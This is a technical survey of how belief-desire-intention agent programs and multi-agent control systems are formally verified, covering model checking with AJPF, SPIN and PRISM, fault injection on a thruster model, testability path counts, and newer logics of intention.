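# Formal Verification of Belief-Desire-Intention Agents and Multi-Agent Control Systems, with Fault Injection

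## Agents that control machines, and how they can be verified

Formal verification uses mathematical logic, usually with a computer doing the searching, to establish whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. For autonomous machines such as pilotless aircraft, submarines and spacecraft, much of this work concerns the software that chooses what the machine does next. Engineers often write that software as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Their main verification technique is model checking, which automatically examines every behaviour of a model to see whether a stated property holds. They combine it with fault injection, which means deliberately adding faults to the model, such as a dead sensor or a jammed valve, and checking it again.

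### From a theory of intention to a program

The belief-desire-intention vocabulary comes from the philosophy of action, where Bratman (1987) developed a planning theory of intention. An intention settles what a person will do, which even a strong desire does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) presents Bratman's view that intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration and serve as starting points for reasoning about means. They belong to partial plans, which people fill in as the time to act approaches.

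*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied the idea to machines. If an agent recalculates the best action at every instant, the world may change before it finishes. Plans reduce the amount of calculation needed. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there, and can ignore every option that would make her miss it. The paper's architecture therefore has a filter that discards options incompatible with existing plans, and an override that lets the agent reconsider when something important happens. The override is hard to tune because too much sensitivity makes the agent deliberate all the time, while too little makes it continue with a plan that no longer suits the situation.

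In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave the theory a logic in which possible futures form a branching tree. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) added an interpreter, the program loop that runs such an agent, and distinguished agents by how they give up commitments. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops commitments accordingly, and an open-minded agent does the same for both beliefs and desires. Their air-traffic system OASIS, then on trial at Sydney airport, had a single-minded scheduler. Even if the wind changed, it kept to a landing sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could make its slot.

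A gap remained between BDI theory and working systems. Rao (1996) attributed it to the complexity of theorem proving and model checking in such expressive logics, which had led programmers to represent beliefs, desires and intentions as plain data structures. Rao's answer was AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language with an exact mathematical account of what each program does. Most of today's agent languages descend from it. This exact account makes verification possible because it fixes the set of executions that a checker has to explore. A "belief" in such a program is only a stored formula, which can be false.

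### One turn of the reasoning cycle

De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, reduce the interpreter to a loop of four steps: collect events, update beliefs, select plans, execute one step of an intention. The programmer supplies the plans in advance as rules. Here is one for a spacecraft with a spare thruster, in the style of these languages:

`+broken(t1) : { B spare(t2) } <- shut(t1), use(t2), +active(t2)`

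The part before the colon is the trigger, here a new belief that thruster t1 is broken. The braces hold the context, a condition on what the agent already believes. The part after the arrow is the body, which lists the steps to carry out.

Suppose the fuel pressure at t1 collapses. In the first step of the cycle, a report of the breakage enters the agent's event queue. In the second, the agent adds `broken(t1)` to its beliefs. In the third, the interpreter looks for rules with a matching trigger, finds this one, confirms that `spare(t2)` is among the beliefs and adopts the body as a new intention. In the fourth, it executes only `shut(t1)`. The cycle then restarts, so the agent takes in new information before it reaches `use(t2)`. If t2 has failed in the meantime, what happens to the rest of the plan depends on how the language handles failure.

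### Decisions above, control below

The agent in this example does not handle pressure readings directly. Below it, a feedback controller repeatedly measures the state of the machine, compares it with a target and uses equations to adjust the outputs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives "a thruster is broken" as an example of the information the agent uses, and "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" as an example of what the controller uses. An abstraction layer between them turns the controller's numbers into facts for the agent and the agent's decisions into commands for the controller.

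*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a pilotless aircraft controlled by an agent and an autopilot. The autopilot can fly to a given destination, and the agent steps in only when the destination changes or something goes wrong. The paper uses formal verification for the agent's decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control, and trials in real surroundings for the hardware. This division is practical because the agent's choices depend on a limited number of yes-or-no facts, while the physical quantities in the continuous control can take infinitely many values.

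The older alternative was to model the whole system as a hybrid automaton, a state machine in which each state contains equations for the continuous quantities. Dennis and colleagues found two main drawbacks. The values a quantity can reach in one state depend on its value on entry, which depends on earlier states, so an analyst cannot generally check the decision-making states alone. The tools also handle large amounts of discrete reasoning poorly. Checking the agent separately avoids both problems, but it changes the requirement from "nothing bad ever happens" to "the agent never believes that something bad happens". To prove the second requirement, Dennis and colleagues give the agent every combination of inputs that its program can receive, including combinations that may never occur in practice. The proof therefore holds whatever the sensors report, but it does not show that the reports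 are true, so an agent with a faulty pressure sensor can satisfy its specification while the spacecraft tumbles.

Machine learning is usually confined to components below the agent. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022), a BDI agent chooses a rover's waypoints and tasks, while neural networks perform narrower functions such as classifying images. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys systems in which learned components help handle the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. As such components make more of the agent's choices, fewer of those choices are governed by written rules that a model checker can explore.

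A multi-agent system consists of several interacting components, each with its own local state and choice of actions. OASIS had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for sequencing, wind and coordination, with up to seventy or eighty agents at a time. Modelling a system this way is worth the added complexity when components hold different information, or when success depends on messages that may not arrive. If a single program sees all the data and issues all the commands, one ordinary model is simpler. A multi-agent model can also allow each agent to be verified separately. Dennis and colleagues did this for a pair of rescue robots, one that finds a trapped person and one that lifts the rubble. They checked that the searcher always sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that the lifter, on receiving such a message, eventually believes that the person is free.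 If messages always arrive, it follows that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. The assumption about messages is explicit, so an engineer can dispute it.

### A thruster as a transition system

Model checkers work on transition systems. A transition system has a set of states *S*, one or more initial states, a relation *R* that links each state to its possible successors, and a labelling that gives the basic facts true in each state. A run is an infinite sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … that starts in an initial state and follows *R* at every step. The state space consists of all the states that runs can reach and the steps between them.

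Take a controller for a thruster whose fuel needs a heated catalyst. It has four states and starts in Idle.

| State | Heater | Valve | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | off | shut | Idle, Warming |
| Warming | on | shut | Firing, Idle |
| Firing | on | open | Firing, Closing |
| Closing | on | open | Idle |

In the Closing state, the valve is shutting but still lets fuel through. The Warming state can lead back to Idle because an operator may cancel the burn.

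Requirements on such a system concern time, so engineers write them in a temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Its three main operators are these, at any position in a run:

- □φ, "always φ": φ is true at this position and at every later one.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ": φ is true at this position or at some later one.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ is true now or at some later position, and φ is true at every position before that.

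A system satisfies an LTL formula if every run from an initial state satisfies it. The formula □(open → heater), where → means "implies", requires the heater to be on whenever the valve is open. It holds because the valve is open only in Firing and Closing, and the heater is on in both. The formula □(closing → (heater U idle)) requires that, once the valve starts to close, the thruster eventually becomes idle and the heater stays on until then. This also holds, since Closing leads only to Idle.

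Now try □(open → ◇shut), the requirement that every burn ends. It fails, and the model checker returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the property:

Idle, Warming, Firing, Firing, Firing, …

The checker searches for a run that satisfies the negation of the property, here ◇□open, which means that from some point on the valve stays open forever. The run is infinite, but the checker can report it as a short initial sequence of states followed by a loop. The engineer then decides what to do about it. The controller may need a timer that limits each burn. Alternatively, a stop command may always come in practice but be missing from the model. In that case, the result depends on an environment assumption, a statement about the world that someone should write down and test.

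Computation tree logic (CTL) describes branching futures. It writes "always" as G and "eventually" as F, and puts A ("on every run from here") or E ("on some run from here") in front of each temporal operator. The until property above becomes AG(closing → A[heater U idle]), which still holds. AG(open → AF shut), which would guarantee that every burn ends, fails for the same reason as its LTL counterpart. AG(open → EF shut) requires only that a burn can still end, and it holds because the controller can always move from Firing to Closing and then Idle. LTL cannot express this weaker property, because an LTL formula describes one run at a time, without the other runs the system could have taken. CTL, in turn, has no equivalent of ◇□open.

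### What testing, checking and proving establish

A test campaign could fire this thruster a thousand times, send a stop command after each burn, and still miss the burn that never ends. Testing can reveal faults, and it is the only one of the usual methods that exercises the real valve, but it cannot show that no bad run remains. Model checking can show this for a finite model, and if the property fails, it produces a run that violates it. Theorem proving deduces the property from a logical description of the system, so it can also cover infinitely many cases at once, such as any number of thrusters or any real-valued pressure. However, a failed proof attempt does not by itself give the engineer a counterexample. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) preferred model checking partly because proofs usually needed costly experts. That was a fair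 judgement of the tools of 2011, but AI systems that write machine-checked proofs have since weakened it.

Exhaustive checking is limited by the size of the state space, which multiplies with every component. Twelve independent thrusters of the kind above have 4¹² = 16,777,216 joint states. An agent with ten yes-or-no beliefs multiplies this by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to about 17 billion. At a million states a second, searching them all takes nearly five hours. With twenty more such beliefs, the search takes more than five centuries. These figures are upper limits, because runs never reach some combinations and good checkers can skip states that make no difference to the property. Even so, this growth is the reason for keeping agents small and the facts they use coarse. Storing a pressure reading in sixteen bits multiplies the count by 65,536, whereas storing only whether pressure is low doubles it.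 In MIRI's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher gave the same reason for keeping the agent as small as possible: its rules remain readable as their number grows, but the analysis does not scale as well.

### Faults, errors and failures

The table describes only how the thruster's designers intended it to work. This is called a nominal model, and checking it does not cover any other behaviour.

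Engineers who study dependability distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a component's departure from its intended behaviour, such as a valve jamming open. An error is a resulting wrong condition inside the system, such as a stored belief that the valve is shut while fuel is flowing. A failure occurs when the system as a whole stops delivering what its users need, as when a spacecraft turns away from its target. A fault does not always lead to an error, or an error to a failure. A valve that jams open in the middle of a burn causes no trouble until the burn should end, and a controller that compares its belief with a flow sensor's reading may correct the error before it causes a failure. The terms also depend on where one draws the system's boundary, since the failure of a valve is a fault within the larger system of the spacecraft.

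Fault injection turns the nominal model into a faulty model, the same model extended with possible faults. To let the valve jam, add a fifth state, Stuck, with the heater on and the valve open. Closing can now lead either to Idle or to Stuck, and Stuck leads only to itself. (A jam is one failure mode, or way of going wrong; a valve might also leak or open at random.) Then check the old properties again. □(open → heater) still holds, so the system tolerates the fault as far as that requirement goes. □(closing → (heater U idle)) does not, and the counterexample shows how the trouble arises:

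Idle, Warming, Firing, Closing, Stuck, Stuck, …

The branching property AG(open → EF shut), which held in the nominal model, also fails because no path leads out of Stuck. The thruster needs a way to recover, perhaps a second valve upstream, and the engineer can add one to the model and repeat the check before anyone builds it. Each added fault enlarges the search. With five states each instead of four, the twelve thrusters have 5¹² = 244,140,625 joint states, over fourteen times as many as before.

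## Model checking the program of a BDI agent

Unlike the thruster controller above, whose four states fit in a table, a BDI program does not come with a list of its states. Each state is a combination of beliefs, goals and unfinished intentions, and the checker has to obtain these states from the code. Program model checking applies the checker to the executable program, because a proof about a separate, hand-written model would not rule out errors in the program itself.

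### Translating AgentSpeak

Between 2003 and 2006, Bordini, Fisher, Visser and Wooldridge worked out a way to model check programs written in AgentSpeak, the language for which Rao had given an exact semantics. They translated these programs into the input languages of two existing model checkers. SPIN, from Bell Laboratories, reads models written in Promela, and Java PathFinder (JPF), from NASA, checks Java programs.

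Neither tool has built-in support for beliefs or intentions. The translation therefore had to rebuild the agent's belief base, plans and stacks of unfinished steps using the constructs in the checker's language, and then express the requirement in the same terms. Dennis and colleagues, who built the successor to this system, call such work tedious and error-prone, and describe the resulting models as very difficult to understand.

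The encoding also served only one language, because it reproduced how an AgentSpeak interpreter handles events and plans. In 3APL, by contrast, a rule can replace part of a plan that is already under way, and a GOAL agent picks its next step from a set of conditional actions based on its current beliefs and goals. Dennis and colleagues list ten BDI languages, none of them likely to displace the rest. Supporting all ten on two checkers would require twenty translators, each with its own argument that it preserves what the program does.

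### An interpreter that a checker can run

In a project planned to start in September 2006, Dennis and colleagues at Liverpool and Durham moved the work from the model checker to the interpreter. Their framework, MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages), has two parts. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a set of Java classes for building interpreters of BDI languages. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a version of JPF that can check statements about beliefs, goals and intentions.

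Building an interpreter starts from the language's operational semantics, a list of rules that each describe how one step changes the agent's state. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, give this rule for adding a belief:

⟨BB, +b : I, S⟩ → ⟨BB ∪ {b}, I, S′⟩

Here BB is the belief base, I is the stack of things still to do, and S is the current stage of the reasoning cycle. If the instruction "+b" is on top of the stack, the rule removes it, adds b to the belief base and moves the agent to the next stage. The AIL supplies this and other common rules as Java code. The language designer selects the rules that fit, writes the missing ones and arranges them into stages. An interpreter for GOAL took about two weeks to write, and one for a smaller language, SAAPL, took about a week. Because all these interpreters store beliefs and intentions in the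 same classes, AJPF can also check a system whose agents use different languages.

The team wrote a language of its own, Gwendolen, to test the toolkit. Dennis and Farwer, in *Gwendolen*, divide its reasoning cycle into six stages:

1. Select an intention.
2. Find the plans that apply to it.
3. Choose one of them.
4. Carry out the top step of the intention.
5. Collect perceptions.
6. Collect messages.

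A perception creates an intention to change a belief instead of updating the belief base directly, so the agent can use a plan to assess how far to trust the source before changing the belief.

JPF, a special Java virtual machine, then runs the interpreter, the agent's program and a Java model of the agent's surroundings together. Wherever execution could continue in several ways, for instance when either of two agents could run next, JPF saves the state, follows one option to the end, and then returns to try the others.

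The agent code under test is thus the code that will control the machine. The interpreter may differ, because most languages have a standard interpreter that is faster and more convenient than the AIL version. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster compare this substitution to choosing another C compiler. The comparison is fair, but compilers have bugs too, and according to the 2012 account of the AIL, its developers had not proved the GOAL interpreter equivalent to the published semantics.

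### Which moments become states

By default, JPF distinguishes states that differ only in Java implementation details, such as a counter that the interpreter keeps for statistics. AJPF configures JPF to ignore such fields. AJPF also groups instructions into atomic sections, inside which JPF cannot switch threads or backtrack. Most importantly, the interpreter determines when the agent has reached a state worth recording, usually at the end of a full reasoning cycle.

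When Bordini and colleagues checked that a single agent eventually picks up an object, plain JPF visited 11,080 states in 7 minutes and 3 seconds, while AJPF visited 11 states in 4 seconds.

Coarse recording can hide a violation of a property, as a small program of Dennis and Farwer helps to show. An agent starts with the beliefs that its hands are empty and that a block is available. Its only plan adds the belief that it has picked up the block, and then deletes the belief that its hands are empty. AJPF proves that the agent eventually believes it has the block. It refutes the claim that the agent never believes both that it has the block and that its hands are empty, because the agent holds both beliefs between the addition and the deletion. Gwendolen carries out one step per cycle, so a checker that records every cycle records this contradiction. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis,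 2024) describes a setting under which AJPF records a state only where execution branches. With that setting AJPF can miss the contradiction, so whoever writes the property has to know which states AJPF records.

### What "the agent believes p" means

AJPF's property language is LTL with a few extra operators. For an agent *a* and a simple fact *f*:

- B(*a*, *f*): *a* believes *f*.
- G(*a*, *f*): *a* has the goal of making *f* true.
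- I(*a*, *f*): *a* has that goal and has selected a plan for it.
- A(*a*, *f*): the last action that changed the environment was *f*, and *a* performed it.
- P(*f*): *f* is true in the environment, whether or not any agent has noticed.

The 2024 manual adds an operator for an agent's intention to perform a particular action. Temporal operators can enclose any of these operators but cannot appear inside them, and the belief operator B cannot contain another B. Users can therefore specify that the lifting robot eventually believes the person is free, but not that the searching robot believes the lifting robot believes this.

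AJPF evaluates B(*a*, *f*) by calling the procedure that the agent's interpreter uses to test a plan's condition. This procedure looks for *f* among the agent's stored beliefs or, in later versions of the AIL, tries to derive it from them with rules the programmer supplied. B(*a*, *f*) is therefore true in exactly the states where a plan with the condition "B *f*" could go ahead.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, by contrast, each situation has a set of worlds that the agent considers possible, and the agent believes *f* if *f* is true in all of them. The agent therefore believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. If it believes that the valve is shut and that no fuel flows through a shut valve, it also believes that no fuel is flowing, because this is true in every world where both of those beliefs are true. A Gwendolen agent with the same information believes that no fuel is flowing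 only if someone has stored this fact or written a rule to derive it. An agent in Rao and Georgeff's logic also cannot believe both *f* and its negation, provided it considers at least one world possible. The AIL has a consistency check for new beliefs, but by default the check accepts everything.

The stored version is more useful for verifying a program because it takes little computation to evaluate and concerns the data the program will act on, including its gaps and contradictions. However, theorems about ideal believers do not carry over to it.

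### Searching for a bad run

As in the thruster example, AJPF searches for a run that satisfies the negated property. It turns the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a small state machine that reads infinite runs. Some of the automaton's states are accepting, and it accepts a run if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often while reading the run. AJPF then explores pairs of one program state and one automaton state. When the program moves to a new state, the automaton moves too if the facts in that state allow it, and the resulting pair becomes a new node in the search. A counterexample is either a reachable loop through an accepting state or a run on which the program stops while the automaton is in an accepting state. If the search exhausts all the pairs without finding one, the property holds.

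In an exercise in the manual, agent ag1 holds a block and agent ag2 holds a flag. The property ◇B(ag2, hold(block)) requires ag2 to believe at some point that it is holding the block. The automaton for the negation, □¬B(ag2, hold(block)), has a single working state that loops to itself as long as ag2 lacks this belief. AJPF finds a path of seven program states, all paired with that automaton state. Along this path, ag2 puts down the flag, acts once more and goes to sleep, ag1 puts down the block, and ag2 wakes and goes back to sleep. The programmer can replay the run outside the checker by feeding the recorded sequence of choices to the interpreter.

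Some counterexamples are due more to the model than to the agent. Dennis and Farwer tried to prove that if one agent asks another to pick something up, the first eventually believes the job is done. The proof failed because JPF allowed a run in which the second agent never got a turn. Ruling out such runs requires assuming that the scheduler is fair, which is another assumption about the environment.

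### An aircraft with an unreliable radar

The following Gwendolen program, from Dennis and colleagues, controls a very simple pilotless aircraft:

```
name: ua
Initial Goals:
  fly [perform]
Plans:
  +!fly [perform] : {⊤} <- +airborne;
  +airborne : {⊤} <- normal, +normalFlight, +direction(straight);
  +collision : {B airborne} <- evade;
```

The agent starts with the goal of flying. This goal triggers the first plan, whose condition ⊤ is always true, so the agent adds the belief that it is airborne. That new belief triggers the second plan, in which the agent performs the action `normal` and records two facts about the flight. A new belief that a collision is coming triggers the third plan, in which the agent performs `evade` if it also believes it is airborne.

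The program does not determine whether another aircraft is on a collision course or whether the radar reports one, so the model of the surroundings has to choose. Suppose it makes both choices freely once the agent has settled into normal flight. JPF explores all four combinations.

| Aircraft on collision course | Radar report | Agent believes `collision` | Agent evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
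| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no |

The first property to check is □(B(ua, collision) → ◇A(ua, evade)), which means that whenever the agent believes a collision is coming, it eventually evades. A run violates this property if at some moment the agent has the belief and from then on never evades. The automaton for the negation can stay in one state, or move to a second, accepting state when the agent has the belief and `evade` is not its latest action. It can stay in the second state only until the agent evades. In the two rows with a radar report, the automaton can make this move, but the third plan then fires and the agent evades, so the automaton has no legal transition. In the other two rows, the belief never arises. The automaton therefore accepts no run, and the property holds.

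Replacing the belief with the fact gives □(P(collision) → ◇A(ua, evade)). In the second row, the other aircraft is there, the automaton jumps, and nothing ever forces it out, because the agent has no reason to act. The property fails, with the run in which the radar misses the aircraft as the counterexample, even though the program is unchanged and contains no error. Deriving the second property from the first also requires □(P(collision) → ◇B(ua, collision)), meaning that the agent comes to believe in every real threat. This concerns the radar, so checking the agent cannot establish it. Engineers have to support it with tests of the radar or use a monitor to detect violations in flight.

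Random perceptions can also expose real mistakes in the program. Suppose the radar can report a threat so early that the agent handles the report before it believes it is airborne. The third plan's condition is then false, and Gwendolen drops any event that is not a goal and has no applicable plan. The agent keeps its belief in the collision but takes off and never evades, because the triggering event is gone, so even the property about beliefs fails. The model in the table could not expose this mistake because it allowed radar reports only during normal flight.

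Dennis and colleagues gave the radar a reliability of 90 per cent. They checked the property about beliefs with AJPF and the property about the world with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. (Their printed formula for beliefs lacks the outer □, so it constrains only the first moment of the run, but their explanation makes clear that they meant the whole run.) PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that the aircraft evades whenever there is a threat. This equals the radar reliability they had put into the model, so it mainly confirms that the translation to PRISM works. It also shows that the gap between the two properties is exactly as large as the sensor's error rate.

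### State counts and running times

In 2012, Dennis and colleagues tested the framework on three kinds of program. In the first, a manager offers tasks to other agents one at a time and accepts the first that volunteers. The second is a family of auctions in which bidders can pool their money. For example, agents with 100 and 150 each lose to one with 200, but win together with 250. In the most elaborate auction, an agent whose coalition loses stops trusting its partner and looks for a new one. In the third, two robots collect and burn rubbish on a grid of 25 squares.

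For the first kind, they proved that the manager eventually believes all its goals are achieved, and for the auctions, that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won. The number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents, and they describe the successful examples as having five agents or fewer. With three agents bidding for one task, the state counts for six properties ranged from 79 to 294, depending mostly on the temporal part of the formula. This is expected in theory, because the automaton treats "the agent believes f" as a plain yes-or-no fact.

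These numbers are very small by the standards of model checking, but the paper describes its system as relatively slow. The rubbish robot example shows how slow it is, because the team had checked the same property of an earlier AgentSpeak version using both of the old translations.

| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated for SPIN | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| AgentSpeak translated for JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours |
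| Gwendolen in AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

SPIN explored about 5,100 states a second, and AJPF explored fewer than one. AJPF is slow because JPF has to simulate a great deal of Java between one state and the next. In a March 2023 run reproduced in the manual, the checker executed about 117 million bytecode instructions to produce 2,055 states, or about 57,000 instructions per state. That run took 14 seconds, which is a much higher rate of states per second than in 2012, though on a different program and machine. AJPF's generality does not seem to be what makes it slow. It took half as long as the older JPF translation made for AgentSpeak alone, although the comparison is rough because JPF had changed in the meantime.

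### Handing the model to SPIN or PRISM

If producing the states is the slow part, it makes sense to do it only once. In the two-stage method, AJPF runs the program through all its possible executions without checking any temporal property. It numbers the states, records which of a chosen list of facts are true in each, and writes the resulting graph to a file. For SPIN, each state is written as a label followed by jumps to its successors. Another tool can then check any number of properties of the graph.

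Dennis and colleagues measured the effect on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites. The first property was that the agent never believes something bad has happened. Each later property added an assumption. For example, the second required this only of runs in which, whenever the agent has told satellite 1 its assigned position, the agent eventually believes that the satellite is holding that position.

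| Property | AJPF alone | Producing the model | SPIN | Total with SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s | 11 min 21 s |
| 2 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s | 13 min 9 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s | 15 min 37 s |
| 4 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s | 18 min 29 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s | 22 min 10 s |
| 6 | ran out of stack memory | 22 min 3 s | 24 s | 22 min 27 s |

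Using SPIN gains almost nothing when checking a single property, but it saves time when one model is reused for several. AJPF alone needed just over 80 minutes for the first five properties. The model made for the sixth contains all the facts that the others mention, so on these figures one could produce it once and check all six in about 23 minutes. SPIN also handled the sixth formula, for which AJPF could not build the automaton.

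Exporting the model rules out some shortcuts. When AJPF checks that an event eventually happens, it can stop exploring a branch once the event occurs, but an exported model has to be complete. In the simple aircraft program, AJPF needed 4 states for its own check and 16 for the export. Exporting also adds another tool that must be trusted, and a certification authority may want separate evidence for it.

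PRISM needs probabilities as well as states, so the programmer writes each random event in the environment as a choice from a list of options with given probabilities. In normal execution, the program picks one option at random. Under AJPF, the same code makes JPF follow every option and label each with its probability. AJPF took 1 to 19 seconds to produce each of five aircraft models, which had between 16 and 408 states, and PRISM then took 1.3 seconds for each. The programs are small; the larger ones have 22 plans in total for an aircraft and an air traffic controller. Exporting to PRISM lets users answer questions about probability, which AJPF cannot handle at all. Later work builds probabilistic models of BDI agents directly.

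### Could testing be enough?

Model checking two robots on a small grid took nine hours. Could thorough testing replace it? *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) addresses this question by counting the paths through a BDI program. Its agents have several plans for each goal, and when one plan fails they try another until none is left.

In a simple case, a goal has two plans of one action each, and the agent can try either plan first. It can succeed with that plan (2 paths), fail and then succeed with the other (2 paths), or fail with both (2 paths). Two actions therefore produce 4 successful paths and 2 failed ones.

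A plan with two such subgoals and an action before, between and after them can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at any of five points, in a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 ways. A goal with two plans of this kind has 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 successful paths and 2 × 31² = 1,922 failed ones. Adding one more level in the same way gives about 6.3 trillion successful paths and 18.2 trillion failed ones, in a program with only 62 actions. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take nearly 800 years. Most of these paths involve recovery from failure. If every chosen plan worked, the same program would have 128 paths.

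The count is for a program in which every plan is always applicable and every action can fail, so a program with restrictive conditions has fewer paths. Covering every path is also a very demanding standard that testers of ordinary software rarely attempt. Winikoff (2017) therefore revised the analysis in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, using the weaker standard that the tests together should follow every branch of the program at least once. This requires far fewer tests. In the example, the 62 actions have 124 possible outcomes, so 124 tests are enough to produce every outcome at least once.

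A suite of that size is practical and would catch a plan that never works, but it can easily miss faults that depend on a combination. For example, one plan may leave a valve open when its second step fails, while another plan assumes the valve is shut. If one test covers the failure and a different test covers the second plan, both will pass. Model checking covers such combinations without following every path separately, because it explores each state only once. A thousand histories that leave the agent with the same beliefs and intentions, in the same surroundings, take little more work to check than one. The path counts are therefore strong evidence against exhaustive testing, but they do not measure the work needed for model checking, which depends on how much of its history the agent stores.

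### The tools today

The framework remains in use as research software. The 2024 release includes Gwendolen, a Gwendolen variant for agents that control physical machines through an abstraction layer, and GOAL, along with the exports to SPIN and PRISM. The MCAPL project page lists applications up to 2024, including a study of agents that limit the personal data they collect. Dennis's installation instructions require Java 8, which dates from 2014, because the packaged version of JPF does not work with later versions. An engineer who uses the framework to verify a BDI program must also write the model of the agent's surroundings in Java.

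## Logics, proofs and probabilistic models of BDI agents

AJPF searches the states that an agent's program and a Java model of its surroundings can reach together. Researchers also use logics of belief and intention, proofs that a computer checks line by line, and models that give each outcome of an action a probability. These methods need different inputs and are used to answer different questions about the agent.

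### What an intention implies

Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic models beliefs, desires and intentions in the same way. An agent has a set of worlds it considers possible, a set it desires and a set it intends, and it believes, desires or intends whatever is true in every world of the corresponding set. Each world is a tree of branching futures.

The logic also ties the sets together. For every world the agent considers possible, there must be a desired world that is the same tree with some branches pruned (or none). For every desired world, there must be an intended world pruned in the same way. Pruning never adds a future, so if every intended world contains a future in which the valve shuts, every world the agent considers possible contains one too. With B for belief, D for desire and I for intention:

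I(EF shut) → D(EF shut) → B(EF shut)

The rule does not extend to statements about all futures, because pruning can turn a possibility into a certainty. An agent can therefore intend that the valve will certainly shut while believing only that it may shut. This fits Bratman's view that people can reasonably intend things they are not sure of achieving.

The logic also distinguishes an agent's intentions from their side effects. An agent can intend a burn, and believe that every burn uses fuel, without intending to use fuel. The logic allows this because some desired and intended worlds need not match any world the agent considers possible. Otherwise, the agent would also intend to use fuel, and would still have a reason to burn it after finding a way to turn the spacecraft without using any.

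### A newer logic and a flaw in its axioms

BPICTL, which Cao (2025), in *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, presents, adds belief (B), preference (P) and intention (I) to CTL. An agent desires φ if it prefers φ and believes φ is false. The axiom that connects the attitudes with time is:

I φ → (P φ ∧ B ¬φ ∧ B EF φ)

An agent that intends φ therefore prefers it, believes it is not yet true, and believes it can become true. Cao models preference and intention by attaching a list of sets of states to each state, instead of using possible worlds. The agent intends φ at a state if that state's list includes the set of states where φ is true, so it need not intend everything that follows from φ.

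Cao gives proofs that the axioms are sound (every provable formula is true in every model) and complete (every formula true in every model is provable). Cao also concludes that provability is decidable, meaning that a computer can always determine in finite time whether a formula is provable. The argument is that any consistent formula has a model with at most 2ⁿ states, where *n* counts its subformulas and their negations, so a program could try every model up to that size. With ten subformulas, the limit is already about a million states, and no computer could try all the models of that size.

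The axioms of BPICTL prevent agents from intending anything. One axiom states that an agent that intends φ, and believes φ and ψ equivalent, also intends ψ. Suppose an agent intends the valve to be shut. It then believes that the valve is not shut now. It also believes that a contradiction, such as "the valve is both shut and not shut", is false. Two false statements have the same truth value, so the agent believes them equivalent and must intend the contradiction. Another axiom, given above, then requires it to believe that the contradiction can come true, which the logic forbids. A similar argument rules out desires. Cao's sample model satisfies the axioms, but its agent has no intentions.

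One could block this argument by requiring the agent to believe that φ and ψ will always be equivalent, not just now. The soundness theorem also needs repair. One temporal axiom is used to infer that φ can stay true forever from a premise about the present state, which is valid only if the premise also holds at later states. Completeness and decidability would need new proofs for the corrected axioms.

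These problems do not affect the model-checking algorithm, because it does not use the axioms. It marks each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the innermost. For B EF shut, it first marks the states where the valve is shut, then works backwards, adding the mark EF shut to every state that can reach one of them. Finally, it marks a state with the whole formula if every state the agent considers possible from there is marked EF shut. For I shut, it checks whether the set of shut states is on the list. The user must supply the whole finite model, including those lists. Cao reports no experiments and gives no method for extracting the lists from an agent's program.

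### Generating plans from a strategy formula

Logic can also help produce an agent's program. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that a group of agents has a strategy to bring something about whatever the other agents do. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents ATLantis, a tool that takes a model of the agents and their world, with goals written in ATL, and produces AgentSpeak plans. For every combination of facts that the agent may know or be unsure of, ATLantis uses the model checker MCMAS to find a strategy and converts it into a plan. The agent then needs no search at run time. After each perception, it drops its current plan, picks the one that matches its new beliefs and performs that plan's first action.

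Léveillé's example is a game on a grid of four rows and three columns, where two agents must reach a treasure and mine it together. Each can mine only once. ATLantis took just under five minutes and generated 11,025 plans for one agent. The method produces this number because an agent's possible rows form one of 15 non-empty sets, its possible columns form one of 7, and there are two agents to locate (15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025). On a ten-by-ten grid, the same calculation gives about 1.1 trillion plans.

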